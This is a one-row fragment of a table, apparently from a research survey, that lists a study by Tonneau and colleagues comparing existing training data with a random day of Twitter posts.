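| Setting, and some targets | Tonneau and colleagues | Existing training data to a random day of Twitter | None |
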